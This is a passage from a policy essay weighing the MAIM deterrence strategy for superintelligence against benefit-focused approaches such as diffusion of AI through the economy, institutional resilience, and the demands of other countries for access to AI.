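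These figures are not comparable, so they are weak evidence that defence is crowding out everything else. About $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, which earlier budgets did not count as AI, and the figures leave out classified programmes. The proposed cut to the National Science Foundation was part of a wider reduction in civilian spending, and nobody has shown that deterrence theory contributed to it. Private investors put around $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, many times what either part of the government spent, and most of those companies sell to civilians.

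A security scare can even lead governments to fund civilian benefits. Liu and Widder recall that American politicians compared the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science and languages. Earlier attempts to pass federal aid for schools had repeatedly failed, though Congress might have funded education without the scare.

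The evidence about researchers is more worrying. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that prosecuted several academics. Anxious scientists were probably more likely to respond, and most of them did not work on AI. Still, the United States depends heavily on Chinese-born AI researchers, so losing even a modest number of them would matter.

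Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties, and they want special visas for such people. They also want AI companies to share information about dismissed employees who might be security risks. A government could do both, but it would have to persuade foreign scientists that the information sharing would not be used against them because of where they were born.

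Figures on joint research are harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic had stopped most travel, so politics may explain only part of the slowdown. Counts of published papers also leave out work that companies keep secret to protect their profits, as they would even without rivalry between states.

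Export controls can harm countries that are not rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries outside 18 close allies to about 50,000 advanced chips each over the following years, with exceptions for approved companies. Poland, Switzerland and India were among those facing limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, so nobody can measure how it would have affected them. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one project could still have completed a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about two months, but it would have found it harder to serve a large population while also training new models. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 had a more visible effect because it cut off users in every country.

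Deterrence and civilian safety conflict most clearly over software flaws. To measure deterrence, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose counting the critical "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's maker, that could disable a major AI project. A flaw is useful for sabotage only while it remains unfixed, and a rival's data centre may run the same software as a hospital. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use until hackers stole it. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier that could have protected the hospitals, but they would have had much longer to install it if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

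### Spreading the technology

Ding disputes the assumption that the country that invents the best AI will gain the most power from it. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, compares three industrial revolutions, in which Britain rose in the early 19th century, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War, and Japan challenged the United States in the late 20th century. For each, he tests whether a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries or by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through its whole economy. He finds more support for the second explanation.

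Jeffrey Ding uses Japan as a cautionary example. It led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says Japan kept pace with American productivity growth in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in those that used it. He attributes success in spreading a technology largely to education that gives many people ordinary engineering skills, rather than to a few brilliant inventors.

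A country with less advanced AI can gain more from it if more of its economy uses it. Suppose that one country's AI raises a firm's productivity by 10% but only 20% of its economy uses it, while another country's older system raises productivity by 6% and reaches 70% of the economy. Productivity rises by 2% in the first country and 4.2% in the second.

On this view, export controls on chips address the wrong problem, because they try to keep inventions from a rival when adoption matters more. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* summarises Ding's advice as "running fast", which includes more training for engineers and help for small businesses. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because more of its universities meet a basic standard and a party-led economy is poorly suited to encouraging thousands of small firms to adopt a new tool.

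Others see China as the country that has understood the importance of adoption. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, describes a strategy of cheap, downloadable models that other countries can easily use. But in a discussion recorded for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa separates the race for the best models from the races to spread AI at home and abroad. He doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

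Ding's argument suggests that a country may not have to choose between defence and AI's benefits. He and Dafoe find that electricity changed warfare slowly and indirectly, and mainly helped armed forces that could draw on a strong electrical industry. If AI follows the same pattern, teaching nurses and factory managers to use it will also make a country militarily stronger. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly agree, noting that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany adopted it more effectively before the Second.

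The disagreement is about whether the pattern of past industrial revolutions will hold for AI. Three revolutions are a small sample, and people did all the inventing in each. If an intelligence recursion gave one state a decisive weapon within a year, good engineering colleges would not help its rivals. If progress is slower, Ding's advice would bring a state more power and prosperity than a strategy aimed mainly at being first.

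### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace. They also think many AI executives wrongly assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake because they too focus on how capable the models are. Two of the three had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

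Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test. AI that cut discovery to one year would reduce the total from eleven years to eight. Halving the trial time would save slightly more, and regulators could start on that without waiting for a better model. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulation and better regulation could shorten trials safely.

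They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. Because they expect capable models to remain widely available, they want society to withstand misuse even when controls on the models fail. Spending on resilience is often useful in peacetime too. A hospital with secure computers and spare protective equipment is better prepared for both an AI-assisted attack and an ordinary epidemic, while a cyberweapon aimed at a Chinese data centre does not provide these benefits.

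Hendrycks and his co-authors also value resilience, and say that keeping dangerous AI from terrorists would allow more time to build resilience. But Kapoor and colleagues may underestimate the limits of resilience. They plan to test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, and so far expert reviewers have rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, hospitals and regulators might have to adapt faster than they ever have.

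### What a delay would cost

MAIM would not delay every benefit of AI, since companies could keep selling models that help doctors or teachers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, hospitals can keep gaining from existing models for many years. A standoff would hold back more of AI's benefits if only superintelligence could provide some of them, such as cures that human researchers have failed to find, or if rivals attacked ordinary data centres by mistake.

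Suppose that superintelligence would bring benefits for the next hundred years, but that building it immediately carries a 20% chance of a disaster that prevents all of them. Building it now gives an average of 80 years of benefits. Waiting five years leaves at most 95, so the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 16%. If the wait did not reduce the risk at all, the average would fall to 76 years.

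The average does not show who would lose from a delay. About 60 million people die each year, and those who died during the wait would gain nothing from a safer result. Someone who gives great weight to people already alive will therefore accept more risk than someone who cares equally about later generations. The objection is strongest against a standoff that halts AI development without making AI safer, and MAIM alone does not require governments to spend the extra time on safety research.

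### What other governments ask for

Countries outside the two great powers have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in the rules. In July 2024 the African Union adopted an AI strategy centred on development, including agriculture, health and education. The following year African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. The UN General Assembly approved two resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, that called for helping poorer countries use the technology. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI open to every member state.

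Many governments have good reason to feel left out of international work on AI. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. Membership is a poor measure of influence, however, and the initiatives produced principles rather than binding rules. Many of these governments also worry about weapons, so concern about security extends beyond Washington and Beijing. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further UN talks on autonomous weapons and only three voted against.

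Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, suggests that widespread use of AI may matter more for Asian countries than who has the smartest model. This is an economist's opinion rather than any government's policy, but it would explain why cheap Chinese models attract even countries that distrust China.

MAIM would give these countries little say. Any state able to sabotage an AI project could in principle influence it, but few have the necessary spies, hackers or missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to restrict AI to "responsible states" and count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors, without explaining who would decide which states those are. The Nonproliferation Treaty was also unequal, but states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the others promised to help them obtain it. Countries that accepted limits on AI chips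 would have good reason to demand a similar promise in writing.

### Peace first, and benefits afterwards

Supporters of deterrence answer that nothing else is possible without peace. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and in that time the world has eradicated smallpox and lifted billions of people out of extreme poverty. A nuclear war could have ended all of this within hours. If deterrence prevented one, it has done more for human welfare than most health programmes.

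That may well be true, but historians cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, and luck also helped. Deterrence was also expensive: a Brookings Institution study estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. More important for AI, limits on data centres, unlike limits on warheads, might deprive patients of medical advances. The peace argument justifies some sacrifice to prevent a war over AI, but it offers much less guidance on how to keep that sacrifice small.

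Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer more specifically that they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because rivals would be less likely to sabotage a project they could inspect. Meanwhile ordinary AI would make countries richer, and leaders with more to lose would become more open to détente. The powers could then develop superintelligence together through a slow recursion under international supervision, with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

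This is a serious reply, and it shows that they do not regard deterrence as an end in itself. But it takes up only a short passage of a long paper and leaves most of the difficult questions open. They do not say which countries would supervise the recursion or what share each would receive. The Netherlands could bargain with its chip-making machines, but Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold. Growth may not bring détente, since China's trade with the United States grew enormously while relations deteriorated.

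Hendrycks and his co-authors also leave it unclear when the wait would end. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and they want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near that level. As they stress, AI developers have no theory comparable to the well-understood physics that let the bomb's designers calculate their risk. Developers might therefore never be able to show that they had met the standard. In the hundred-year example, once the risk had fallen to 1%, removing the rest would be worth waiting only about one more year. Someone who counted the benefits over thousands of years would wait much longer. The states in the standoff would have to agree on which of these standards to use before any of them could know when the benefits would come.
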